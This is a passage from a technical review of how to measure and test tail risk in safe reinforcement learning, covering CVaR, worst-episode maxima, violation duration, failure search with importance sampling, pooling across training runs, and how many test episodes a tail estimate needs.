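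$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C_1,\dots,C_N)\big]=m\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N\Big).$$

| Test episodes | Expected maximum | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6m | 3.3m |
| 100 | 5.2m | 3.3m |
| 1,000 | 7.5m | 3.3m |

CVaR_0.1 is m(1 + ln 10) however long the test is. Running more episodes makes its estimate more accurate, but the quantity that the maximum estimates depends on the number of episodes. Real costs usually have an upper limit, such as 1,000 for the robot, so the maximum eventually levels off, but this can take a very long test. The robot that averages one disaster per 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of a maximum cost of zero in 100 episodes and a 37% chance in 1,000.

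The expected maximum of N episodes is a spectral risk measure with the spectrum σ(u) = Nu^(N−1). Kim and colleagues' power spectrum is the case N = 10. The maximum from a 100-episode test is therefore a valid estimate of the expected maximum of 100 episodes, but a noisy one, because the test gives only one such maximum.

Maxima from two studies are comparable if they come from the same number of episodes, on the same task, with the same episode length and distribution of layouts, and if the studies combine training runs in the same way. With exponential costs, averaging the maxima of five equally good policies, each tested on 20 episodes, gives about 3.6 times the mean cost, while taking the highest of all 100 episodes gives about 5.2 times the mean. If the tests differ in size and the individual costs are available, researchers can draw random subsets of the smaller size from the larger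 test and average their maxima. Without the individual costs, the comparison is informative mainly when the policy with more test episodes has the lower maximum, since more episodes tend to produce a higher maximum.

*BCPPO* tests each policy on 20 fixed evaluation seeds, so the figure it reports as the mean of the worst 5% is the highest cost observed. If costs were exponential with mean m, this figure would average 3.6m, about 10% below the true CVaR_0.05 of 4.0m. The paper's algorithms all face the same 20 seeds, so it is fair to compare their figures with each other, but not with a CVaR_0.05 from a longer test.

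### Inspecting a failure

Engineers can replay the worst episode, unlike a tail average, to see which layout caused the trouble, what the agent did, and whether it could have done better.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, examined individual collisions involving the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They used a method that searches for failures to generate one set of 300 episodes, which contained nine collisions and ten near misses. For each collision, they calculated the braking needed to avoid it. In four, this exceeded 7 m/s², more than the truck could manage, so they classified these as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures, a distinction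 that a collision count would miss. Some of those four may still have been avoidable, because collisions passed this braking limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, and a planner that had slowed down earlier might have escaped.

Inspection can also reveal a pattern behind the bad episodes. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, tested agents on balancing a double pendulum, a task in which doing well tends to incur safety costs. Two algorithms that constrain mean cost, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, met the constraint by pursuing the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Some of their costliest episodes resembled those of an agent trained without a constraint. A tail average would show that such episodes exist, but not that they depend on the starting position.

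### Brief events and long violations

An episode cost of 30 could come from 30 brief contacts with hazards or from one contact lasting 30 steps. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to distinguish the two. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few occasional ones and teaches the agent less about where the unsafe region begins. EMCC applies to exploration during training, not to a finished policy.

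The calculation starts with a rollout, D, which is the batch of episodes that an algorithm collects between updates. For each episode τ, let L_τ be the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and T_τ the episode's length. The score of the rollout is

$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{L_\tau}{T_\tau}.$$

Eckel and colleagues divide training into thirds and, within each third, average the highest 10% of these scores. An EMCC of 0.5 means that the longest violation in the worst rollouts lasts half an episode on average.

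Two comparisons from their experiments show how EMCC can differ from cumulative cost. Circle2D-3 is their own small navigation task, with episodes of up to 50 steps and a budget of 5. SafetyPointCircle1 is a Safety-Gymnasium task with a budget of 25. The WCSAC algorithm constrains the CVaR of cost.

| Task and algorithm | Cost per training step | EMCC by third of training | Mean cost after training |
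|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D-3, CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 8.28 |
| Circle2D-3, WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.01 |
| SafetyPointCircle1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 74.73 |
| SafetyPointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 182.4 |

On Circle2D-3, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost per step during training, but by the last third of training, WCSAC's long violations took up half an episode, compared with a fifth for CPO. On SafetyPointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian had twice the cost per step but shorter violations, so ranking the algorithms by cost per step gives the opposite order from ranking them by violation length.

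The SafetyPointCircle1 result is less convincing than it looks, because the maximum depends on sample size here too. TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per rollout on this task and SAC-Lagrangian only one. The highest 10% of maxima over 20 episodes correspond to roughly the worst 0.5% of individual episodes, so TRPO-Lagrangian faced a much harsher test. This objection doesn't weaken the CPO result, because CPO had a lower EMCC than WCSAC even though it collected ten episodes per rollout to WCSAC's one.

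A policy with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. On Circle2D-2, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to cut straight across the forbidden region. Its final policy had a mean cost of 9, over the budget of 5, but its EMCC was only 0.18, which is nine steps out of 50. CPO met the budget with a mean cost of 4.94 but had a worse EMCC of 0.30. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

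*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later measured how long violations last in finished policies, using 22,500 simulated episodes of robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. For each safety rule, it reports the median length of the longest unbroken violation in each violating episode. The medians were one to four control steps (0.05 to 0.2 seconds) for excessive contact force, 24 to 57 steps for tilting a held object too far, and 42 to 47 steps for displacing a nearby object, because the object stayed where the robot had pushed it. Counting excessive force only when it lasted at least two steps removed 64% of the force violations in one benchmark and 30% in the other.

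Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm. A short impact can break something, and if the limit is 200 newtons, a step count gives a force of 201 newtons the same weight as one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore also score how far the worst violation exceeds its limit. Duration matters more for harms that build up with exposure. *SafeManip* (2026) reports the share of time steps spent in an unsafe state and the share of episodes with any violation, but neither figure shows whether the unsafe steps were consecutive.

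When a violation occurs in an episode also matters. Suppose one robot enters a hazard at step 100, leaves at step 200 and stays out until the episode ends at step 1,000, while another enters at step 900 and is still inside at the end. Both have a cost of 100 and a longest violation of 100 steps. But only the first robot recovered, and the second might have stayed in the hazard much longer if the episode had continued. A plot of accumulated cost against time shows the difference.

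*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures recovery for agents whose environment changes abruptly during operation. It compares the violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after a change with the rate 3,000 to 5,000 steps after it. It also reports the highest rate in any 1,000-step window. Further changes can fall inside these windows, so the comparison does not isolate recovery from a single change. The "time to safety" in *CSPO* (2026) instead measures recovery during training, as the number of epochs until an algorithm's cost returns to within budget.

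### Keeping every episode within budget

Some applications cannot tolerate any over-budget episode. The corresponding requirement is an almost-sure constraint,

$$P(C\le d)=1.$$

Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that handle separate requests, each with its own budget.

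Sauté RL trains for this requirement by adding the remaining share of the budget, z, to what the agent observes. At the start of an episode z is 1, and each step subtracts that step's cost divided by d:

$$z_0=1,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{d}.$$

Costs are never negative, so once z falls below zero, the episode stays over budget. From then on, the agent receives a fixed penalty in place of its usual reward. If the penalty is infinite, any policy with a chance of going over budget has an infinitely bad expected score. Sootla and colleagues prove that if some optimal policy has a finite score, it is also the best policy under the almost-sure constraint. There may be no such policy, for instance if the robot can't avoid the hazards in some layouts.

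In practice, training needs a finite penalty, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with extreme costs, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems.

On a simpler pendulum task, the Sauté agents never went over budget in testing, and the paper describes these policies as safe with probability 1. But 100 test episodes for each of five training seeds cannot establish that. A policy that goes over budget with probability p stays within budget for N independent episodes with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.001, it has a 90% chance of passing 100 episodes and a 61% chance of passing 500. Clean episodes can put an upper limit on p, but they cannot show that p is zero. One over-budget episode, however, is enough to show that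 a policy can violate the constraint.

On a harder task from Safety Gym, a few of the Sauté agent's runs did go over budget. Training with a CVaR constraint, apparently on the worst 1%, left a significant number of runs over budget. Tetteh and Fleming tried four versions of the Sauté approach on PointGoal1, and none was tail-safe, let alone safe in every episode.

Establishing an almost-sure constraint requires either checking every possible episode, which is practical only in small deterministic environments, or a proof about the actual cost of each episode. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) proves that its method keeps every trajectory within a "feasible" set of states and budgets, but in a random environment this guarantees only the expected cost. The method adjusts the remaining budget according to how costly the next state is expected to be, so an unlucky step can increase the budget.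 The update reduces to subtracting the costs actually incurred only when the environment is deterministic.

### Searching for bad episodes

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict from the starting conditions whether an agent would fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures of weaker versions from earlier in its training. They then drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

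For a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, the search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car, the search took five episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The humanoid had trained for 300,000 episodes, and a random test of that length would still have had about a 6% chance of finding no fall.

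The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. Replaying the starting conditions of old failures is less reliable, since the agent may have learned to handle them. *DreamTest* (2026) also searches with a predictor trained on past episodes. It warns that outcomes recorded during training can be out of date and that searches seeded with known failures may find the same ones again, so it reruns every case with the finished agent and counts only new failures.

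Focusing tests on the cases that look hardest can also miss failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may succeed at a difficult task and fail an easier one, so it recommends spreading tests widely when nobody knows where the failures are. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) instead corrects its predictor as test results from the new agent arrive.

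Warner and colleagues compared two search methods on the truck. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to add noise to the truck's perception, rewarding it for causing collisions and for keeping the noise as likely as possible. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on noise sequences, then repeatedly discards the safer sequences and retrains on the rest. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. In 300 episodes each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision 94.6% of the time and diffusion-based failure sampling 3.1%.

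Both methods tested the same planner, and their percentages differ because they search differently, so neither percentage is the truck's collision rate. In a preliminary experiment, changing only the adversarial agent's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut its success rate from 96% to 3%. The 94.6% also came from far less probable noise than the 3.1%, and mostly repeated similar patterns. The searches do prove that the truck can crash under the assumed noise, which the random test did not.

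### From failures to a failure rate

A search can yield a failure rate if researchers know how much more often it chose each condition than the environment would have. Let P(x) be the probability of starting condition x in normal operation and q(x) its probability in the search. Weighting each failure by P(x)/q(x) gives the estimate

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{episode } i \text{ fails}\},$$

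a technique called importance sampling.

Suppose 1% of layouts are cluttered, and a robot goes over budget in 20% of those and never in open layouts, so its overall probability of going over budget is 0.2%. A search that chooses cluttered layouts 90% of the time will find failures in 18% of its episodes. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.9, or 1/90, so the weighted failure rate is 18% divided by 90, or 0.2%, which matches the true probability.

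The correction works only if the search has some chance of choosing every condition in which the agent might fail. If the robot also goes over budget in 0.1% of open layouts, the true figure is about 0.3%, but a search confined to cluttered layouts will give 0.2% however long it runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian et al., 2026) avoids such gaps by reserving a share of its search for scenarios chosen without regard to predicted risk.

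The estimate can still be poor if some conditions have only a small chance of being selected. If the search samples open layouts 10% of the time, a failure in one has a weight of 0.99/0.1, or 9.9. A search of 1,000 episodes will probably contain no such failure and give an estimate of about 0.2%. If it contains one, the estimate rises to about 1.2%. Uesato and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a limited search will often underestimate the true risk when the predictor underrates some conditions.

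Estimating a failure rate takes many more episodes than finding one failure. With importance sampling, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. That is a 34-fold reduction; the reduction for finding a single fall was about 3,100-fold.

The same weights can correct the other statistics of episode cost. Multiplying each episode's cost by its weight before averaging gives the mean cost, and weighting each excess (C − η)⁺ in the minimisation formula gives CVaR. The weights have to come from a realistic model of normal operation. Warner and colleagues chose their noise as an upper bound on what the truck's sensors should produce, so even a correctly weighted collision rate would describe driving with that upper-bound noise rather than normal operation.

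## Worst cases over episodes, time steps and training runs

A tail statistic describes the worst members of a population, so it is meaningful only when the population is specified. The choice of population can change whether an agent passes a test. Tests of constrained agents usually use episodes from one trained policy, but researchers also apply CVaR to training runs, time steps and changes in performance during training.

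| Population | What each member contributes | Risk described |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes of one policy | Total cost of the episode | A deployed robot has a very costly episode |
| Training runs of one algorithm | One summary figure for the resulting policy | Training produces a bad policy |
| Time steps | Speed, force or cost at that step | The robot passes through dangerous moments |
| Successive evaluations during training | Change in performance since the previous evaluation | Performance collapses while the agent learns |

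Someone operating a robot with a fixed policy faces the risk of a bad episode. A developer who has not yet trained the agent also faces the risk of a bad training run. Suppose one run in ten yields a policy that incurs a cost of 200 in every episode, and the other nine yield policies that never violate the constraint. All the risk comes from training, and a single test episode is enough to identify the bad policy. If every run instead yields a policy that incurs a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten, choosing between runs does not help, and a short test can easily miss the problem.

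### A separate tail for each population

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed separate measures for these populations in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They measured reward, so their tail contains the lowest values. During training, they applied CVaR to the changes between successive evaluations, which captures sudden drops, and to the drawdown, the fall from the best performance so far. Across runs, they applied it to the runs' final performance. For a finished policy, they applied it to performance over repeated rollouts, which are periods of operation without further learning.

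They compared five algorithms on simulated control tasks, with 30 training runs per task and 30 rollouts of each final policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, and SAC was the more reliable of the two on every training measure. Yet both did relatively poorly on the measures for finished policies, so reliable training did not guarantee consistent behaviour afterwards. The results do not show whether any policy would meet a fixed safety budget, because they are rankings and the measures for finished policies are relative to each algorithm's own median reward.

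In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used part of this scheme for agents that defend simulated computer networks. They applied CVaR only to finished policies, and measured variation between runs and over training time with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. For each setting, they trained 25 policies and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. The score is the average number of compromised machines per step, including machines that the attacker takes and the defender recovers within the same step.

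The study compared dense rewards, which penalise every compromised machine, with sparse rewards, which give a signal only in a few situations, such as when no machine is compromised. In Yawning Titan, the simpler simulator, the best sparse reward led to a mean of 2.00 compromised machines and a mean of 2.16 in the worst 5% of cases. The figures for the most elaborate dense reward were 6.21 and 6.52. In MiniCAGE, which simulates a company network of 13 machines, the mean and the tail disagreed:

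| Reward in MiniCAGE | Mean score | Worst 5% | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.46 |
| Sparse, positive and negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 0.47 |
| Standard dense | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.31 |
| Sparse, negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 0.19 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that well-designed sparse rewards yield better and less risky policies. Their MiniCAGE results support this for the mean but not for the tail, where the standard reward scores about a third lower than either of the two best sparse rewards. The negative sparse reward has the worst mean and the smallest spread between runs, so its runs were consistently poor.

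The paper's definition of its tail measure also leaves some doubt about whether the population is episodes or training runs. The text specifies evaluation rollouts, but the formula uses symbols that stood for the averages of whole training runs a few lines earlier. The worst 5% of 25 run averages would be little more than the worst run, whereas the worst 5% of 1,000 episodes is 50 episodes.

### Tails over time steps

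Some quantities, such as a robot's speed, are dangerous at a particular moment. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) constrains the CVaR of such quantities directly. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR and shares its minimisation form. The CVaR is taken over time steps, with step t weighted by (1 − γ)γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half the weight.

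The method was tested on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with random noise added to the agent's actions. On four navigation tasks, the mean cost over the last ten evaluation episodes was zero, so all ten were free of violations, though ten episodes are only weak evidence about the tail of the cost distribution. An unconstrained agent had mean costs of 38 to 207. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 on the Button task and from 21.9 to 13.6 on Goal, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 on Push.

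On the speed tasks, Lee and colleagues plotted the distribution of speeds over 100 episodes after training. The learned threshold matched the VaR of this distribution, as it should. That confirms the method controls the tail over steps, but the plot does not show how the fast steps were divided among episodes.

This division can decide whether a policy is tail-safe. Suppose a robot should stay below 1 metre per second, each faster step costs 1, and the budget is 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. A separate rule limits the average speed over the fastest 10% of steps to 1 metre per second, with all steps weighted equally. The robot moves at 0.9 metres per second in 97.5% of steps and at 1.2 in the other 2.5%. Its fastest tenth of steps averages

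$$\frac{0.025\times 1.2+0.075\times 0.9}{0.1}=0.975,$$

which is within the limit. If each episode contains 25 fast steps, every episode costs 25 and the policy is tail-safe. If one episode in ten contains 250 fast steps and the rest contain none, CVaR_0.1 over episodes is 250, ten times the budget. The distribution of speeds over steps is identical in the two cases.

The opposite failure can also occur. A robot that moves at 3 metres per second for 20 steps of every episode, and at 0.9 for the rest, has a cost of only 20 per episode, but the fastest tenth of its steps averages 1.32 metres per second. A limit on steps suits harm that depends on how intense a single moment is, such as the force of a collision, and a limit on episodes suits harm that accumulates.

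When the quantity at each step is 0 or 1, as with contact with a hazard, the tail over steps adds almost no information beyond the violation rate. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that the CVaR of such a variable is the probability of a 1 divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. Over steps, that probability is the violation rate.

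Testers have less choice when a task has no episodes, as with a battery in a power network that may run indefinitely. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) minimise the CVaR of the cost of a single period once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. They point out that this measure does not distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters of them. If clusters do more harm, a tester can compute the CVaR of total daily or weekly costs.

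Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, object to any fixed horizon for an agent that never stops learning, because a finite horizon ignores everything after it and an infinite one would require infinite memory. This problem is serious for an agent that has to assess its own risk as it learns, but less so for an outside tester, who can choose a horizon that suits the application and start a new window when the last one ends.

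### Averaging runs or pooling their episodes

Researchers with several training runs can compute CVaR for each run and average the results, or pool all the episodes and compute CVaR once. Averaging and pooling give the same mean and over-budget probability if every run has the same number of test episodes. The averaged CVaR, however, can be lower than the pooled CVaR but never higher.

Suppose three training runs produce two policies with a cost of 0 in every episode and one with a cost of 90 in every episode. Their CVaR_0.1 values are 0, 0 and 90, which average 30. If the episodes are pooled instead, a third of them have a cost of 90, so the worst tenth all do, and the pooled CVaR_0.1 is 90. If the third policy's episode cost were 60, the average would be 20, within a budget of 25, but the pooled CVaR_0.1 would be 60.

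The minimisation formula explains why the average is never higher. For run k, let g_k(η) be the expression that the formula minimises, with the expectation taken over that run's episodes. With K runs of equal size,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{pool}}_\alpha=\min_\eta\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k(\eta)\ \ge\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min_\eta g_k(\eta).$$

The pool must use one threshold for all runs, while the average lets each run use its own best threshold. The resulting inequality is called concavity in the distribution. Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves it differently and notes that the pooled value equals the average when the runs have the same VaR_α. The inequality is consistent with subadditivity, which concerns two costs added within the same episode, because pooling mixes episodes from different policies.

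Because costs are never negative, the pooled CVaR is also at most the sum of the runs' CVaRs. With K runs of N episodes each, the pooled tail contains αKN episodes. Even if they all came from one run, their total cost would be at most K times the total cost of that run's αN worst episodes. The average of three runs' CVaRs can therefore understate the pooled CVaR by a factor of at most three, and the example with costs of 0, 0 and 90 reaches this limit.

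Averages over test conditions have the same weakness. The tail score of 2.16 that Bates and colleagues report for Yawning Titan is an average over five network sizes and three rules for the order in which attacker and defender act. In the hardest of these 15 settings, with 50 machines and a random order, the same reward led to a mean of 18.04 compromised machines. This setting supplies 6.7% of the episodes, so the worst 5% of the pooled episodes must average at least 18.04. An operator defends one network, not a random mixture of sizes, so separate results for each setting are more useful than either the averaged or the pooled tail score.

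Averaging can also understate tail risk within one system. In an energy storage example by Wang and colleagues, the best policy cycles through three battery levels. The CVaR_0.1 of the cost over the whole cycle is 18.41, but the average of the CVaRs at the three levels is 13.66.

VaR is less predictable. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that VaR is neither concave nor convex when distributions are mixed, so the average of several policies' VaRs can be above or below the VaR of their pooled episodes. If three policies always cost 0, 0 and 90 per episode, the average VaR_0.1 is 30 and the pooled VaR_0.1 is 90. If the third policy instead costs 90 in only 15% of its episodes and 0 in the rest, the average is still 30, but the pooled VaR_0.1 is 0 because only 5% of the pooled episodes cost anything.

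Pooling correctly describes the risk for a fleet in which equal numbers of robots use each policy, and for a developer who will train once and deploy the result untested. It is wrong for someone who will choose one policy, because their risk depends only on that policy.

A third option is to require every run to pass. Tetteh and Fleming average CVaR_0.1 over runs in their tables, but call a method safe only if every run is tail-safe. Either this rule or pooling can be the stricter test. Suppose the budget is 25, and one policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, while another has a cost of 250 in 1% of episodes and zero otherwise. Both policies pass with a CVaR_0.1 of 25. In the pool, 0.5% of episodes have a cost of 250 and 50% have a cost of 25, so the pooled CVaR_0.1 is 36.25, which exceeds the budget. If instead one policy out of three has a cost of 60 in a tenth of its episodes and all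 other episodes have zero cost, the pooled CVaR_0.1 is 20, which is within the budget, although one run fails with 60.

The result of the every-run rule also depends on the number of runs. If an algorithm produces a tail-safe policy 90% of the time, the probability that every run passes is 73% with three runs, 59% with five and 7% with 25. A study with more runs is therefore more likely to label the same algorithm unsafe. Listing the CVaR of each run avoids this problem and lets readers calculate the average or count the failures. To calculate the pooled figure, they need the individual episode costs.

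### Episode length and starting conditions

Even for a single policy, a population of episodes is not fully defined unless the episode length is specified. Tetteh and Fleming use episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25, while McCarthy and colleagues use 400 steps with a budget of 10. Both budgets allow 0.025 violations per step, but the tails of the two episode distributions are not comparable.

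Suppose a robot has one chance in 10,000 at each step of getting stuck in a hazard until the episode ends. With 400 steps, its CVaR_0.1 is about 79, roughly eight times the budget of 10. With 1,000 steps, it is about 484, roughly 19 times the budget of 25. Longer episodes give the robot more chances to get stuck and more time to accumulate cost afterwards.

Episode length has the opposite effect on a robot that touches hazards briefly and at random, because random contacts even out over a long episode. If each step has an independent 1.7% chance of a violation, CVaR_0.1 is nearly 12 for 400 steps, which is over the budget for that length, and about 24.5 for 1,000 steps, which is within it. Rescaling a tail in proportion to episode length would give the wrong answer for both robots, so a test should use the same episode length as the robot's actual operation.

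The starting conditions can matter even more. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 for one method. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27, but CVaR_0.1 rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With 16 hazards, return fell to 6.8 and CVaR_0.1 reached 397. The two-hazard result did not fit the trend, and one training run per setting is too few to establish a general rule. Still, a test that draws mostly sparse layouts will probably show much lower tail risk than one that draws crowded layouts.

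Tetteh and Fleming also reset episode i with the same random seed for every policy, so policies tested on the same task face the same 100 layouts. This makes comparisons fairer, but pooling three runs gives 300 episodes on only 100 layouts. If a rare trap appears in none of those layouts, pooling more runs will not reveal it.

### Risk assessed at the start or at every step

The CVaR of an episode's total cost is a static risk measure, meaning it assesses the whole episode from the start. An agent could instead reassess its risk at every step, but the two approaches can lead to different actions. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with rewards, which translates into costs as follows.

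A robot reaches a junction in 10% of episodes and otherwise incurs no cost. At the junction, one route always incurs a cost of 30. The other incurs a cost of 15 with probability 90% and 60 with probability 10%. Viewed from the start of the episode, the worst 10% of episodes are exactly those that reach the junction. CVaR_0.1 is therefore 30 if the robot plans to take the certain route and 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 19.5 if it plans to take the uncertain one. Only the uncertain route keeps CVaR_0.1 within a budget of 25.

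Once the robot is at the junction, CVaR_0.1 covers only the worst tenth of outcomes from there. It is now 60 for the uncertain route and still 30 for the certain one, so a robot that reassesses its risk abandons its original plan. The resulting policy fails the test when its risk is measured from the start. Researchers say that static CVaR is not time-consistent because it allows such reversals.

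One remedy is to keep the original plan by adjusting α. At the junction, α would rise from 0.1 to 1, because every episode that gets there already belongs to the original worst tenth. Another is nested CVaR, which works backwards from the end of the episode:

$$c_0+\rho\big(c_1+\rho(c_2+\cdots)\big).$$

Here each ρ is the CVaR_α over what may happen next, given the situation at that step. Nested CVaR is time-consistent, but its caution compounds from step to step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that nested CVaR with α = 0.5 assumes that the worst half of transitions occurs at every step. Over ten steps, this can mean an outcome with a probability of about one in a thousand. In a second example, by Gagne and Dayan, nested CVaR with α = 0.1 rates a certain loss of 4 as better than an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

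Time inconsistency is a problem for planning but not for testing, because a finished policy makes the same choices whichever risk measure the tester uses. The static measure also needs only a list of episode costs, while the nested measure needs the distribution of what can happen next in every situation the policy may encounter. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two policies with identical distributions of total reward, so a tester cannot distinguish them using episode totals. Both have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36.

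*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) gives similar reasons for preferring static measures in evaluation, namely that nested ones are hard to estimate and that people mostly care about the risk of the whole process. A budget for a whole episode is another reason to prefer static measures. Reassessment is more useful during operation, when a supervisor who can stop the robot needs to know the risk from its current position.

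## How many test episodes a tail estimate needs

A reliable estimate of CVaR requires many test episodes because only the worst ones count towards it. In a test of 100 episodes, CVaR_0.1 is calculated from only the worst ten, while the mean uses all 100.

When costs vary continuously and N is fairly large, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+(1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha N}},$$

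where τ is the standard deviation of costs within the worst share α. The first term reflects differences among the tail episodes, and the second reflects chance variation in how many episodes pass VaR_α. The denominator is the number of tail episodes, αN. For exponential costs with mean m, both τ and the gap between CVaR and VaR equal m, so 100 episodes give CVaR_0.1 a standard error of 0.44m, or 13% of its true value of 3.3m. Halving that error takes 400 episodes.

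### Why the plain estimate is too low

The estimate also tends to be too low because the threshold η is chosen to minimise the sample average of η + (C − η)⁺/α. This average is unbiased for any η fixed in advance, but its minimum over η is, on average, no higher than the true minimum.

This is why the highest of 20 exponential costs, used to estimate CVaR_0.05, averages about 10% below the true value. For CVaR_0.1 from 100 episodes, the shortfall is only about 1%. For the 90-and-10 robot, the same estimate averages about 88, while the true value is 100. The estimate cannot exceed 100, and it falls short whenever the test contains fewer than ten bad episodes, which happens 45% of the time. Averaging the estimates from several training runs reduces the noise but does not reduce this bias.

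When failures are very rare, the estimate has little bias but is very noisy. The robot that spends one episode in 1,000 entirely inside a hazard has a true CVaR_0.1 of 10, but 100 test episodes usually give an estimate of 0, and otherwise 100 or more. Averaged over many such tests, the estimates come to about 10.

Errors of this size can change whether a policy appears to meet its budget. A policy that incurs a cost of 200 in 5% of episodes and zero in the rest has a CVaR_0.1 of 100, four times the budget of 25. A 20-episode test has a 36% chance of containing no bad episodes, in which case the policy appears tail-safe. In a 100-episode test, the policy appears tail-safe if at most one episode is bad, which has a probability of about 4%.

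### What a clean test proves

A policy that goes over budget in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of staying within budget in all 100 episodes of a test, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A developer who tests ten such policies this way has a 99% chance of finding at least one with no overruns, so a policy chosen for having none needs to be tested again on new episodes.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the over-budget probability. After N episodes within budget, the 95% upper limit is the probability p at which so clean a test would occur only 5% of the time:

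$$(1-p)^N=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

If no test episode goes over budget, the 95% upper confidence limit on the over-budget probability is 14% after 20 episodes and 3% after 100. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 10% takes 29 episodes, all within budget. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to tests in which some episodes go over budget. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as one of the usual methods for estimating probabilities by simulation. One over-budget episode in 100 raises the 95% upper limit to 4.7%. To keep the limit below 10%, at most four of 100 test episodes can go over budget.

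These limits assume that the test episodes are independent and come from the conditions the robot will face in operation. Episodes from several policies tested on the same layouts are not independent.

A bound on how often violations occur gives a bound on CVaR only if the cost of an episode is also bounded. For the robot, the largest possible cost is 1,000. If all 100 test episodes have zero cost, up to 3% of future episodes could still each cost as much as 1,000. The mean could therefore be as high as 29.5 and CVaR_0.1 as high as 295. Proving that the policy meets the ordinary constraint on mean cost takes 119 zero-cost episodes. Proving that it is tail-safe takes 1,197, about ten times as many, because CVaR_0.1 can be ten times the mean.

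No valid method can do better than this without an assumption about the costs. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in 0.29% of episodes and zero in the rest has a CVaR_0.1 of 29, but it has more than a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test episodes without incurring any cost.

Showing that a policy is not tail-safe is much easier than showing that it is. If 10 of 100 test episodes each have a cost of at least 100, a threshold fixed before the test, the 95% lower confidence limit on the probability of such an episode is 5.5%. Since costs are never negative, CVaR_0.1 is then at least 0.055 × 100 / 0.1 = 55, more than twice the budget.

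### Confidence bounds for CVaR

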